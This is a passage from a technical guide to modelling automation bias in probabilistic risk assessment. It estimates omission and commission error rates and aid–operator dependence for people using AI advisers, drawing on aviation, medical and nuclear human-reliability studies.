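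| Heeds both, prefers the controller | Follows system | Follows controller | Follows controller |
| Heeds both, prefers the system | Follows system | Follows controller | Follows system |

The tree treats the two pilots as independent. It also assumes that a pilot is equally likely to disregard the system whether or not the controller has given an instruction. Within each disposition, a pilot's response depends only on the advice received, so it doesn't vary with the difficulty of the encounter.

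The collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why the tree includes the controller. TCAS advised a Russian crew to climb, but the controller had told them to descend, and they descended. The other crew followed their own TCAS advice to descend, and 71 people died. Judged by the aircraft's original courses, the collision was unresolved. But if, without TCAS, the Russian crew would still have obeyed the controller and the other aircraft would have stayed level, TCAS arguably induced the collision. An analyst has to define "without the system" before classifying such cases.

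Pilots often don't respond as designers assume. Kuchar and Drumm report that when TCAS advised a climb during monitoring around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006, only 13% of responses were as prompt and strong as assumed in its software. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Espindle and colleagues simulated only pilots who responded as assumed or not at all, so their figures don't cover responses in the opposite direction.

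The 24% may not apply to real emergencies, because some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that the advice was unnecessary. To estimate how pilots respond when a collision is imminent, an analyst would need to separate the dangerous encounters from the many harmless ones.

### Applying the precedents to AI aids

Unresolved and induced risk depend on what would have happened without the collision-avoidance system, while omission and commission events depend on what the aid and the operator did, so the two pairs of categories don't match. Suppose operators miss 36 leaks while the aid is silent, all of which are omission events. The operators would have missed 27 of them without any aid, so those are unresolved risk. The other 9 are induced risk, because the operators would have caught them if they had not been relying on the aid.

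TCAS simulations would not reveal such cases. They compare modelled flight paths with and without the system's advice, so they leave out any pilot who looks out of the window less because TCAS is on board.

The unresolved category also combines failures that the leak model separates. A collision can remain unresolved because the system gave no advice, its advice was wrong, or the pilot ignored good advice. The analyst can add the two parts of the risk ratio only because both are counts of collisions. An oil fire and an overheated reactor are different accidents, so they would need separate ratios or a common measure of harm.

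Analysts also have far less information for estimating how often an AI aid fails. Espindle and colleagues drew on a model of US air traffic built from 24 million flight hours. In a fire analysis, engineers can trace the cables in a room and list the instruments that a fire there could affect. EUROCONTROL assumed that all equipment worked to specification. Analysts can't assume that of an AI aid, because its wrong output is what they are modelling. A language model can also be wrong in too many ways to list.

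Copying the fire guidelines' limit of one false instrument is especially risky. A faulty gauge's reading usually conflicts with those of nearby gauges, which gives the operator a reason to doubt it. A language model that names the wrong section can also generate a plausible account of the pressure, flow and sound readings to match. An analyst who counted these as three false indications might screen the event out as too unlikely, although all three come from one failure of the aid. Readings should count as a check on the aid's advice only if they reach the operator by a separate route, such as the plant's own pressure display, and the operator is likely to look at them.

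## Allowing for dependence between the aid and the operator

An operator who checks the aid's output is a backup for it, but a less effective one if the two tend to fail together. In the example plant, the aid is silent in 9% of leaks, and operators working alone would miss 15%. If these failures were independent, both would occur in 0.09 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 13.5 of every 1,000 leaks. The earlier figures instead give 36 leaks per 1,000 in which the aid is silent and the operator takes no action. Assuming independence would therefore underestimate the frequency of omission events by a factor of about 2.7.

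The dependence has three sources:

- **The aid's output changes what the operator looks at.** An operator who trusts a silent aid may check the pressure display less often. If the aid names section B, the operator looks at B's readings first and may reach A's too late.
- **The aid and the operator use the same sensors.** If a stuck transmitter feeds both the aid and the pressure display, neither shows a fall in pressure.
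- **They find the same cases hard.** A pinhole leak lowers the pressure so slowly that a person and a program can both overlook it, even if neither influences the other.

The failure of a shared sensor should be its own basic event in the fault tree. Suppose a stuck transmitter explains 10 of the 90 leaks in which the aid was silent. The operators had no cue either, so they missed all 10. They missed 26 of the other 80, so p_O with a working display is 26/80, or 0.325, instead of 0.40. A second transmitter could prevent some of the 10 misses, but training could not. Separate sensors can still share a cause. The draft THERP handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), gives the example of misadjusted test equipment, which can lead a technician to miscalibrate every sensor checked with it.

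### The parallel detection model

Strigini and colleagues first considered, then set aside, a model that treats the X-ray reader and the marking software as redundant detectors. It assumes that the reader examines the X-ray unaided, then looks at the software's marks and reviews the first judgement. The software helps only to detect suspicious features, and the reader alone classifies them.

Write M for "software misses the cancer", H for "reader misses it" and K for "reader wrongly classifies it as harmless after one of them detects it". Then

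P(missed cancer) = P(M and H) + P(not both M and H, but K).

If all three failures were independent, this would become

P(missed cancer) = P(M) × P(H) + P(K) × [1 − P(M) × P(H)].

This assumption would let an analyst take the reader's error rates from the plentiful data on people working without software. But the software may change how readers search, and Strigini and colleagues gave several other reasons for not relying on it. Readers may judge a feature differently if the software found it. Detection and classification may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, in which case nobody can measure an error rate for each. And nothing in a clinic forces readers to study the X-ray before they look at the software's marks.

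It may be worth designing the procedure to make the assumptions true. The example plant could require operators to record the pressure readings before they open the aid's screen. That would limit the aid's influence on the operators, but they would still share sensors with the aid, and the same leaks would still be hard for both to detect.

### Covariance

Suppose that, for any particular case, the software's failure makes no difference to the reader's chance of failing. The two can still fail together more often than the product of their average rates suggests, because some cases are harder than others. Strigini and colleagues write the probability that both miss as

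P(M and H) = P(M) × P(H) + cov(p_M, p_H),

where p_M and p_H are the probabilities that the software and the reader miss a given case. The last term is their covariance, which measures whether the two probabilities rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if the same cases are hard for both. It is negative if the software is good at the cases that readers find hard, and a mediocre program could then still be a useful aid.

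The table applies this to 10,000 leaks in the example plant, with invented figures for operators working alone.

| | Ordinary leaks | Faint leaks | All leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Aid is silent | 540 (6%) | 360 (36%) | 900 (9%) |
| Operator alone misses | 900 (10%) | 600 (60%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Both | 54 | 216 | 270 (2.7%) |

The product of the two averages is 0.0135 and the true figure is 0.027, so the covariance is also 0.0135. The manual miss probability m for leaks that the aid does not flag is 270/900 = 0.30, twice the rate for all leaks.

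With the aid present, p_O is 0.40. Shared difficulty therefore accounts for the rise from 0.15 to 0.30, and the aid's influence on the operator accounts for the remaining 0.10. A shared sensor would contribute to the 0.30, because a stuck transmitter misleads an operator with or without an aid. Separating these two effects helps in choosing a remedy. A clearer pressure display would help with faint leaks, while a rule that operators must keep checking the display is aimed at the 0.10 due to the aid's influence.

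### How the mix of cases changes the omission probability

Strigini and colleagues applied their second model, the conditional equation, separately to easy and difficult cancers. They used hypothetical figures but describe the orders of magnitude as realistic.

| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 0.07 | 0.41 |
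| Reader misses if the software succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader misses if the software fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Reader misses overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Weighting the last row by the share of each kind of cancer gives a failure probability of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field.

The same figures give the probability that a reader misses a cancer when the software has failed, which corresponds to p_O. The next table shows the number of cases per 1,000 cancers.

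| | Trial | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses: easy | 56 | 63 |
| Reader also misses: easy | 10 | 11 |
| Software misses: difficult | 82 | 41 |
| Reader also misses: difficult | 74 | 37 |
| Pooled probability that the reader misses | 84/138 = 0.61 | 48/104 = 0.46 |

The pooled probability falls from 0.61 to 0.46 only because the proportion of difficult cancers among those the software missed has changed; the readers and the software are the same. An analyst who used the trial's 0.61 in the field would predict that the software and the reader would both miss about 63 cancers per 1,000, when the true number is 48.

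The mix also determines how much a better aid helps. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers by a factor of ten lowers the overall failure probability in the field only from 0.189 to 0.187, because readers do nearly as well on easy cases without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 0.171. Per 1,000 cancers, the improvement on easy cases removes about 57 software failures but readers miss only 2 fewer cancers, while the improvement on difficult cases removes 37 software failures and readers miss 18 fewer.

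The improvement on easy cancers would also raise the pooled probability from 0.46 to 0.80, because nearly all the software's remaining failures would be difficult cases. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that readers had become complacent.

Using averages for both the aid's failure rate and the effect of a failure on the reader causes a related error. In the field, the software fails on 10.4% of cancers, and the index t (how much a software failure changes the reader's error probability) averages 0.086. If the software never failed, readers would miss 16.6% of cancers. Combining these averages gives 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 = 0.175, which is below the correct 0.189. The missing 0.014 is another covariance, which arises because the software fails most often on the cancers where a failure most increases the reader's error probability.

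In the leak model, the analyst can split the silent branch into ordinary and faint leaks, each with its own p_O. If there is too little data for that, the analyst can use a single p_O weighted by the mix of leaks expected at the plant.

### Average responses and unequal consequences

Averages can also mislead when some failures matter more than others. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) examined radar recordings of 80,955 encounters in US airspace in which TCAS first advised a pilot to climb or descend. It counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. Overall, 56% complied. The estimated probability of compliance ranged from about 4% to almost 100%, depending on circumstances such as whether the advice reversed the aircraft's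 existing climb or descent.

They then ran collision simulations with every pilot having a 66% chance of responding, and again with the chance varying between encounters but still averaging 66%. The risk ratio was 21% higher with the varying probabilities when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did. Using the same probability for every encounter understated the risk because pilots were generally less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would have helped most.

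The size of this effect is uncertain. Londner and Moss point out that some of the recorded pilots with low response rates probably had the other aircraft in sight and could safely ignore the advice, whereas the matching simulated encounters needed a response. Whatever the exact figures, an average response rate understates risk if people respond less often where responding matters more, and overstates it if they respond more often there.

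The same thing can happen with commission events. Suppose half the aid's misdirected alerts name section B and half name section C. Operators follow 20% of the alerts for B and 60% of those for C, and the reactor ruptures after 1% of isolations of B and 10% of isolations of C. Multiplying the averages gives 0.40 × 0.055 = 0.022 ruptures per misdirected alert. Treating the sections separately gives (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.10) / 2 = 0.031, which is about 40% higher.

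### THERP's levels of dependence

Reliability analysts have long had a method for handling dependence between two human actions. Swain and Guttmann illustrate the problem with an operator who has a 0.01 chance of failing to open each of two valves. The chance of failing to open both is 0.0001 if the failures are independent, but 0.01 if an operator who fails on one valve always fails on the other.

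THERP has five levels of dependence. If the second task were independent of the first, the probability of failing at it would be k. The table shows the probability of failing at the second task after failing at the first, with k set to 0.15 because operators would miss 15% of leaks on their own.

| Dependence | Formula | Result for k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.15 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.19 |
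| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.27 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.58 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

P(second fails | first fails) = a + (1 − a) × k.

The degree of dependence, a, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. At low dependence (5%), the failure probability of the second action is never below 0.05, however reliable that action is on its own. According to Yang and Park, these values have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

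Solving the formula for a gives a way to estimate it from results:

a = [P(second fails | first fails) − k] / (1 − k).

Yang and Park tried this with student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. In eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. The value of k is a standard 0.001 from SPAR-H. The work shows the method is feasible, but the estimates are too rough to replace the old values.

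### When the first "person" is an aid

An analyst could treat a silent aid as the failed first task and use a THERP formula for the operator. The result depends heavily on k, the operator's failure probability before adjusting for dependence. If k is 0.15, moderate dependence gives 0.27 and high dependence gives 0.58, so no level gives the plant's p_O of 0.40. If k is instead the 0.30 for leaks that the aid does not flag, moderate dependence gives exactly 0.40, but this is a coincidence of the invented figures. The dependence level has to cover both shared difficulty and the aid's influence when k is 0.15, but only the aid's influence when k is 0.30, because that value already includes the shared difficulty.

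Experiments with aids don't fit the levels neatly either. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid, so *a* is about 39%. Doctors' miss rate for cancers that the software failed to mark rose from 62.6% to 69.9%, so *a* is about 20%.

The formulas also have only one category for failure, so they do not separate silence from misdirected advice by the aid, and they give no probability for the particular wrong action that the advice recommends. Nor can they give a result below k after a failure. Herberger and Boring contrast THERP's levels with the full range of probabilistic dependence, which includes negative dependence, where an error makes the next one less likely. An obviously wrong alert could have this effect if it prompted the operator to check every display.

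Correct alerts, the reason for having an aid, are a further problem. They cut the operator's failure probability in the plant to 0.02. THERP has separate formulas for a task that follows a success, but Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, note that current practice gives no credit for earlier successes. This NRC guidance itself covers only increases in error probability, and only between two human failure events in time order. An aid's failure is not a human failure event, so the guidance does not apply to the link between the aid and the operator.

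It does apply to the next link, from the operator to the supervisor. Kichline and colleagues describe three ways one human failure can affect another. The first failure can change the situation, for instance by leaving less time. The two actions can rely on the same information or mental picture, as when a supervisor accepts the operator's belief that B is leaking. The actions can also compete for limited resources, such as staff.

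Swain and Guttmann say that the best way to assess dependence is to calculate conditional probabilities from actual data. If p_O was estimated from operators who faced a silent aid, it is already a conditional probability. Applying the high-dependence formula to p_O = 0.40 would give (1 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.70 and count the dependence twice.

### Representing the causes in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables that affect one another. Each variable has a probability for every combination of the variables that point to it, and learning the value of one changes the probabilities of others. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use such networks for three kinds of dependence between human actions:

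- **Sequential:** the second action arises only after a particular outcome of the first.
- **Static causal:** both actions depend on the same condition, such as a shared procedure or instrument.
- **Dynamic causal:** the outcome of the first action changes the conditions for the second, for example by raising stress.

An analyst can substitute the aid's output for the first human action. Shared sensors and shared difficulty are then static causes of dependence, and the aid's influence on the operator's attention is a dynamic cause.

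For the example plant, "leak is faint" would have arrows to both "aid is silent" and "operator misses the leak". A leak has a 10% chance of being faint, but 360 of the 900 leaks in which the aid is silent are faint, so silence raises the chance to 40%. An operator working alone would miss 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.30 of these 900 leaks, the same figure as before. Adding an arrow from the aid's output to the operator's attention raises this to 0.40. The network represents these effects separately, whereas a THERP level would combine them in one number. The network can also represent the benefit of a correct alert.

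The published demonstration covers only static dependence and shows a small effect. In it, operators have to open relief valves by hand after a nuclear plant loses power. Success in an earlier communication task is evidence that stress is low and the team is working well, so the probability of operating the wrong component falls from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468, or about 2%. This reduction is too large because Cheng and colleagues divide by 1 in the update instead of by the probability of the earlier success, about 0.987. With the correct division, the chance of poor teamwork falls from 0.438 to 0.436, not to the published 0.430.

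A network also needs more numbers than a THERP level does, and for a new aid many of them would be expert guesses. The network's advantage is that a reviewer can see and challenge each one.

### Multiplying protection layers

Layer of protection analysis is a simpler method, common in the chemical industry. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each safeguard. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, applies it to people working with AI, a term that Wen uses broadly enough to include ordinary control, alarm and shutdown systems. The case study is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rises too far. It has four layers:

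| Layer | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Automatic process control | 0.01 |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Automatic safety system | 0.01 |
| Manual shutdown | 0.01 |

Wen assumes that a disturbance is always present, so the accident probability is the product of the four probabilities, or 0.0000001 (one in ten million). As on any path through an event tree, the product is correct only if each probability still applies after all the earlier layers have failed.

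The independence assumption is hardest to accept for manual shutdown. Wen's source table gives 0.01 as the error probability for a trained person under no stress, but the person shutting down manually acts after both automatic systems and the response to the alarm have failed, and may well be the operator who mishandled the alarm. With THERP's low dependence between the two human actions, the shutdown failure probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, and the accident becomes six times as likely. With high dependence, it becomes about 50 times as likely.

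Shared equipment could matter even more. If a single fault had a one-in-a-million chance of defeating all four layers, it would raise the total to about 11 times Wen's figure. A result as low as one in ten million is therefore possible only if such faults are extremely rare.

Wen recognises part of the problem, describing human action as "attached" to each AI failure because people step in after the automation fails. Wen's Bayesian network analysis of the vessel gives an accident probability between 0.00000762 and 0.00011, about 76 to 1,100 times the layer result. Dependence alone does not explain this gap, because the two calculations use different inputs. For example, the network's sensor failure probability is at least 0.105, while the layer analysis uses only 0.01 for the whole control system. To isolate the effect of dependence, an analyst would need to run both calculations with the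 same failure rates.

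## Choosing error rates that match the events

The trees for the example plant need values for p_O, p_F and p_M. Nobody has measured these for nuclear operators working with a language-model adviser, and the Nuclear AI Wiki describes all its figures for AI-assisted operation as illustrative. Stein notes that direct evidence from AI-assisted review of nuclear safety documents is also limited. An analyst usually has to borrow a rate from medicine, aviation or a laboratory, and many published rates that look suitable measure something else.

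### A test for borrowed rates

Before using a published rate, the analyst can ask five questions:

1. What is the denominator? It should be the number of cases in which the aid failed in the way the event describes, not the number of all cases or of participants.
2. What did the researchers count as an error?
3. Did anyone judge the same cases without the aid?
4. Was this the aid's first failure or one of many?
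5. What other evidence could participants use, and how long did they have?

The flying experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) shows how much the denominator matters. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. All but one student (about 97%) followed at least one, and 23% followed all six. Dividing 3.92 by all 100 events would give 4%. Only the 65% is an estimate of the probability that a person follows a given wrong directive.

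The scoring of omission errors suits p_O, because both count only people who took no action.

The conditions match less well. The aid failed 12 times in 100 events, and students afterwards guessed that it was right only about 82% of the time. An operator who has seen two years of correct alerts would probably check less. The students had only 10 seconds to respond to a gauge, and an event occurred every 40 seconds on average. The plant's operator has 16 minutes to respond but may wait months for a leak. The experiment's error rates of 41% for omission and 65% for commission are therefore useful background, but an analyst shouldn't copy them into a plant model.

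In some studies, the comparison group also receives automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, compared doctors who received some wrong AI advice with doctors who received only correct advice. If correct advice helps, the difference between these groups would overstate how much wrong advice raises the error rate above that of unaided doctors, because it also includes the benefit of correct advice.

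### Why two experiments seem to disagree

Wickens and colleagues compared the effects of losing an aid with those of getting wrong advice from it. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system. For those with an aid, it worked perfectly in the first several trials, then suddenly disappeared for one group and gave another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than losing the aid, which made participants slower and only modestly less accurate.

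An analyst might conclude that p_M should be much higher than p_O. But the mammography results of Alberdi and colleagues point the other way:

| Software's output | Cancers missed with the software | Cancers missed without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 47% | 34% | 13 points |
| Correct marks | 19% | 10% | 9 points |

Here readers did worst when the software marked nothing.

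The two experiments probably measured different events. Participants had received a diagnosis from the aid in every earlier trial, so they may well have noticed when it gave none. Their slower responses are consistent with knowing they had to diagnose the problem themselves. This corresponds to a known outage in the plant's event tree. But a leak detector that misses a leak looks the same as it does when there is no leak, so a rate for "automation gone" could be much too low for p_O.

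The 47% for wrongly placed marks is a poor match for p_M because Alberdi and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the reader recalled a patient who had cancer. A reader who recalled her because of a mark on healthy tissue was still counted as correct. In the plant, the same scoring would count isolating B as a success whenever A was leaking.

The 79% figure matches p_O more closely because its denominator contains only unmarked cancers. But Alberdi and colleagues judged six of the cancers in the set to be probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those six, readers missed 67% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 46% without it. An analyst who has already given "no usable reading" its own basic event should use 67% instead of 79%, to avoid counting the undetectable cases twice.

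The bottom row of the table shows that readers with the software also missed more of the cancers that it had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but readers were not randomly assigned, so the group with the software may have been weaker than the control group. If so, the software did not cause all of the 25-point difference for unmarked cancers.

### Two errors in the same case

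In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both omission and commission errors and included an unaided control. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with a list that included one dangerous prescription. For three patients, the software flagged the dangerous prescription. For another three, it missed that prescription and flagged a safe medicine instead. For the remaining three, the students had no software. They could look up any medicine in a drug reference throughout.

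| Software | Missed the dangerous prescription | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The denominators are right because the bottom row includes only cases where the software failed. The researchers also assigned patients to conditions at random, so the unaided figures come from comparable cases.

The software made both errors at once. It gave no alert for the dangerous prescription and a false alert for a safe medicine. In the plant, this combination would be misdirected advice. The false alert might have distracted students from the real problem, or sent them to the drug reference, where they could find it. The 77.8% and 64.3% figures are therefore not clean estimates of p_O and p_F, respectively.

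The analyst also cannot enter the two figures as separate branches after a misdirected alert, because they add up to 142%. Students must have made both errors in at least 42% of these cases. Those cases would be commission events in the event tree, so the analyst would need to know how many students made each combination of errors.

The 8.3% figure is the probability that someone overrides a correct alert. That error belongs to neither automation-bias event and has its own branch. The 49.1% figure comes from conditions resembling a known outage, because Lyell and colleagues told students when no software was checking their work.

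### The 6 to 11% and 11.3-point figures

Stein quotes "negative consultation" rates of 6 to 11% from clinical studies. In a negative consultation, a clinician who has the right answer consults an aid and ends up with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues explain that an earlier review proposed counting these cases to separate automation bias from other errors. The count is therefore useful for studying the aid's influence, but it leaves out clinicians who were already wrong before they consulted the aid.

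The 6% comes from *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999). In the study, 216 doctors and medical students diagnosed difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs. One participant's data were lost. Participants dropped the correct diagnosis from their lists after using the program in 117 of about 1,935 cases, or 6.0%. They had listed it beforehand in only 764 cases, and they dropped it in 15% of those.

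Even the 15% is a rate across all 764 cases, whether or not the program's advice was wrong. If the programs had given wrong advice in a third of those cases, and all the losses had happened there, the rate would be 46%. The published counts don't show how often the programs were wrong, so the analyst can't tell which figure is closest to the rate for wrong advice. Some participants might also have changed their minds without a program, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its diagnoses without one.

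One of the other studies Stein cites for the range was a test of online information retrieval. Reading documents supplied by a search system is a different task from judging a recommendation.

The 11.3-point figure comes from a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, clinicians judged whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%, when they were given predictions from a deliberately biased AI.

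The 11.3 points are excess error, but the trees require total error, which is about 38% here. That total combines clinicians who diagnosed a disease that was absent with clinicians who overlooked one that was present, so it isn't a commission probability. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case of the first kind. The model had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented it as a pneumonia detector, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To estimate p_F, the analyst would take only the assessments in which the AI reported a disease that was absent and calculate the share in which the clinician agreed.

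### Experiments with current AI aids

Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, come closest to reporting both errors for a current product. Thirteen US physicians looked for eight abnormalities in 750 ultrasound images, once alone and once with an AI. When the AI missed an abnormality, readers agreed with it in 70% of cases. When it reported one that wasn't there, they agreed in 76%. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures for how often readers rejected these false findings, which put agreement anywhere from 70 to 77%.)

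Both denominators match the events, but when the AI missed something, it displayed an explicit all clear, "Not Suspected". The 70% may therefore be too high for an aid that displays nothing when it misses something.

The paper gives no unaided error rate for the images on which the AI was wrong, although the same physicians read all of them without the AI. Across all abnormalities, they missed about 46% without the AI. The 24-point difference between this and 70% may overstate the AI's effect, because images that mislead an AI may also be harder for people. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of ear infections, participants did worse on the images with wrong AI diagnoses even without the AI, although there were only three such images.

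There is better evidence for false advice alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI. Half the scans had at least one false AI finding. The table gives the share of these false findings for which readers recommended a further scan or an invasive examination.

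| Readers | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 10 of 30 (33%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Moderately experienced | 11 of 30 (37%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 (37%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

These figures estimate p_F for an action, with a control from the same people and scans. However, each group had only three readers, and only the change among inexperienced readers was statistically significant.

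An analyst modelling a veteran crew shouldn't lower p_O because of this result. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 mammogram readers and found that, among the six best at telling cancers from healthy cases, the detection rate for difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower with the software. Among the other 44, the rate for easier cancers was 1.6 points higher. The analysis was exploratory and measured skill rather than years of experience, but it raises the possibility that expertise protects people from false findings but not from missing what the aid has missed.

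Other recent experiments tested wrong advice and left out silence:

- *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, from 2026, had people sort patterns of light and dark cells. They made errors on 32 to 35% of the patterns for which a simulated AI gave wrong advice, compared with 4% for unaided people.
- *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time and very experienced readers about 55%. A wrong rating can be too high or too low, so these figures combine false alarms with missed disease.
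- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Its design could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to correct anything before they saw the AI's advice.

Some studies report a ratio instead of a rate, and a ratio can't go into a tree without one of the underlying probabilities. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when a wrong first opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. If second readers corrected 20% of wrong human opinions, they would correct about 33% of wrong AI opinions. If they corrected 60%, they would correct about 75%.

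How clinicians respond to a missing alert has received much less attention. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, calls it "almost entirely overlooked". Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed that the product's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. The study did not test whether they were right.

### Rates built into reliability methods

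An analyst who can't find a suitable experiment may turn to a standard method such as SPAR-H. Liu and colleagues reproduce its multipliers, including one for the operator's displays and controls. If these are "Missing / Misleading", the analyst multiplies the basic error probability by 50. This gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for a diagnosis and 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 for carrying out an action.

An aid that fails to alert operators resembles a missing display, while false or misdirected advice resembles a misleading one. SPAR-H assigns all three failures the same 0.5 probability of a wrong diagnosis. That probability would not change even if operators missed 70% of the leaks that the aid didn't flag but followed only 10% of its false alerts.

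The category is also hard to apply to an aid. If the aid is silent, one analyst might rate the leak indication as missing and use 0.5. Another might rate the displays as normal, because the pressure display still works, and use 0.01. The two results differ by a factor of 50, and the multiplier table gives no basis for choosing between them.

The multiplier for time can make the problem worse. SPAR-H multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 0.01 when the operator has far more time than needed, which would reduce 0.5 to 0.005. Spare time helps an operator who knows that something is wrong, but one who trusts a silent aid has no reason to use that time.

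IDHEAS-ECA can separate omission from commission events because it treats omissions as failures of detection and commissions as failures of decision-making. But false and misdirected advice both come under decision-making, so the analyst has to calculate the probability of a decision-making failure once for each, with different conditions. Separating the events also doesn't provide data for estimating their probabilities. According to the Nuclear AI Wiki, SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA would all need to be extended before they could represent AI advisers.

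### Setting a range

If no rate matches, the analyst can start from limits that don't depend on any experiment. An operator with a silent aid is unlikely to do better than one with no aid, so p_O should normally lie between the manual miss probability m and 1, or between 0.30 and 1 when m = 0.30. The lower limit for p_F is the rate at which operators would isolate B without advice.

Experiments can narrow the range. Copying their totals would be a mistake, because unaided people missed 3% of the events in one experiment and 54% in another. It is more reasonable to borrow a, the degree of dependence from the THERP formula, and combine it with the plant's own m:

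p_O = a + (1 − a) × m.

| Source | Missed with a silent aid | Missed with no aid | a | p_O if m = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Care | 69.9% | 62.6% | 20% | 0.44 |
| Skitka | 41% | 3% | 39% | 0.57 |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 79% | 54% | 54% | 0.68 |

The result is a range of about 0.44 to 0.68. The example plant's invented value of 0.40 is just below it, so a real analyst would have to justify a figure that low. Nobody has shown that values of a measured with mammograms or a flying game apply to a control room, and the true value could lie outside the range. But if the decision about the plant would be the same at 0.44 and 0.68, the analyst may not need a better estimate.

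### Asking experts

Experts can help to estimate m. Alberdi and colleagues asked six experienced readers what proportion of their colleagues would detect each cancer without the software. Their average estimates correlated at 0.84 with the actual results. The readers knew where each cancer was and had already judged the same X-rays themselves, so their task was easier than predicting a new situation. The high correlation also shows only that they ranked the cancers well, because it would have been the same if they had halved every estimate.

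People's predictions of how they would respond to an aid deserve less trust. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine on a false automated alert after saying they would not. It is probably better to ask experts about other operators than about themselves, and to give them the full record of conditions. The question should also specify that the aid has failed. Experts asked "How often would operators miss a leak?" may answer for all leaks, but p_O covers only leaks that the aid has not flagged.

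### A simulator study designed around the events

The most direct solution is to measure the probabilities in a plant simulator. Each group of operators would first work with a reliable aid or with no aid, and then face one test.

| State of the plant | Aid's output | Probability measured |
|---|---|---|
| Leak in A | Silent | p_O |
| The same leak in A | No aid | m |
| No leak | False advice: isolate B | p_F |
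| The same leak in A | Misdirected: isolate B | p_M |
| No leak | No aid | Operator's own false alarms |

Keeping the tests separate avoids the overlap in the prescribing experiment. Researchers should record what each operator does to the valves and when, so that isolating the wrong section doesn't count as finding the leak. Checking the pressure display should take as much effort in the test as it does in the plant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

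If the aid fails too often, operators will start to distrust it. Alberdi and colleagues faced this problem because they needed many cancers that the software had missed. They included 20 in a set of 60 cases, compared with about 5 in earlier sets, but kept the number of correctly marked cancers and the rate of false marks close to what readers had seen before. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers.

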